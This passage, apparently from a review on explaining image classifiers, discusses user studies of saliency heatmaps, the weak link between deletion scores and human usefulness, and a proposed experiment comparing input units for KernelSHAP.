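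Those scores measure how well a heatmap locates the object, while deletion scores are meant to test whether it is faithful to the network. Colin and colleagues compared deletion scores with how much each method helped people, and found a weak relationship that may even have been negative. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The comparison covers only six methods, and deletion tests the network on unnatural pictures, so the result doesn't show that faithfulness is useless. An unfaithful heatmap can hardly teach anyone how a network works, but a better deletion score isn't evidence that people will learn more.

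### The missing test of input units

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the input unit. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that changed only the units and tested what people learned about the model. Knab and colleagues compared object masks with superpixels under the same scoring rule, but they asked people only which explanation they preferred.

Most recent studies measure something other than whether the explanations people prefer help them. Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could match concepts, and Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether they could name the object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps for pictures with several objects and chose the object that each heatmap was meant to explain. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave them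 enough information and made them trust the prediction, but it compared different ways of training the network.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Its 21 participants predicted whether two learned features, one for bare branches and one for water, would respond weakly or strongly to a set of pictures. The features are only intermediate steps, so predicting them isn't the same as predicting the network's answer. The experiment took participants 25 minutes on average, even with only two features.

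Two older findings in Müller's review suggest that units could matter. In one study, more experienced radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with heatmaps that showed fine detail than with ones that marked broad areas, but less experienced radiologists did not benefit. In another, people saw a tree of heatmaps that showed how the network's confidence changed with different parts of the picture. They were better than people with a single heatmap at predicting which areas affected the network's answer.

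The missing experiment could test KernelSHAP with four kinds of unit (grid patches, superpixels, object masks and activation regions), using the same number of each, and add an object outline made without the classifier as a placebo. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50. At that rate, running these five conditions on all three tasks would cost about $750. The experiment would probably need more than their 30 people per group, however, because differences between units may be smaller than differences between attribution methods.
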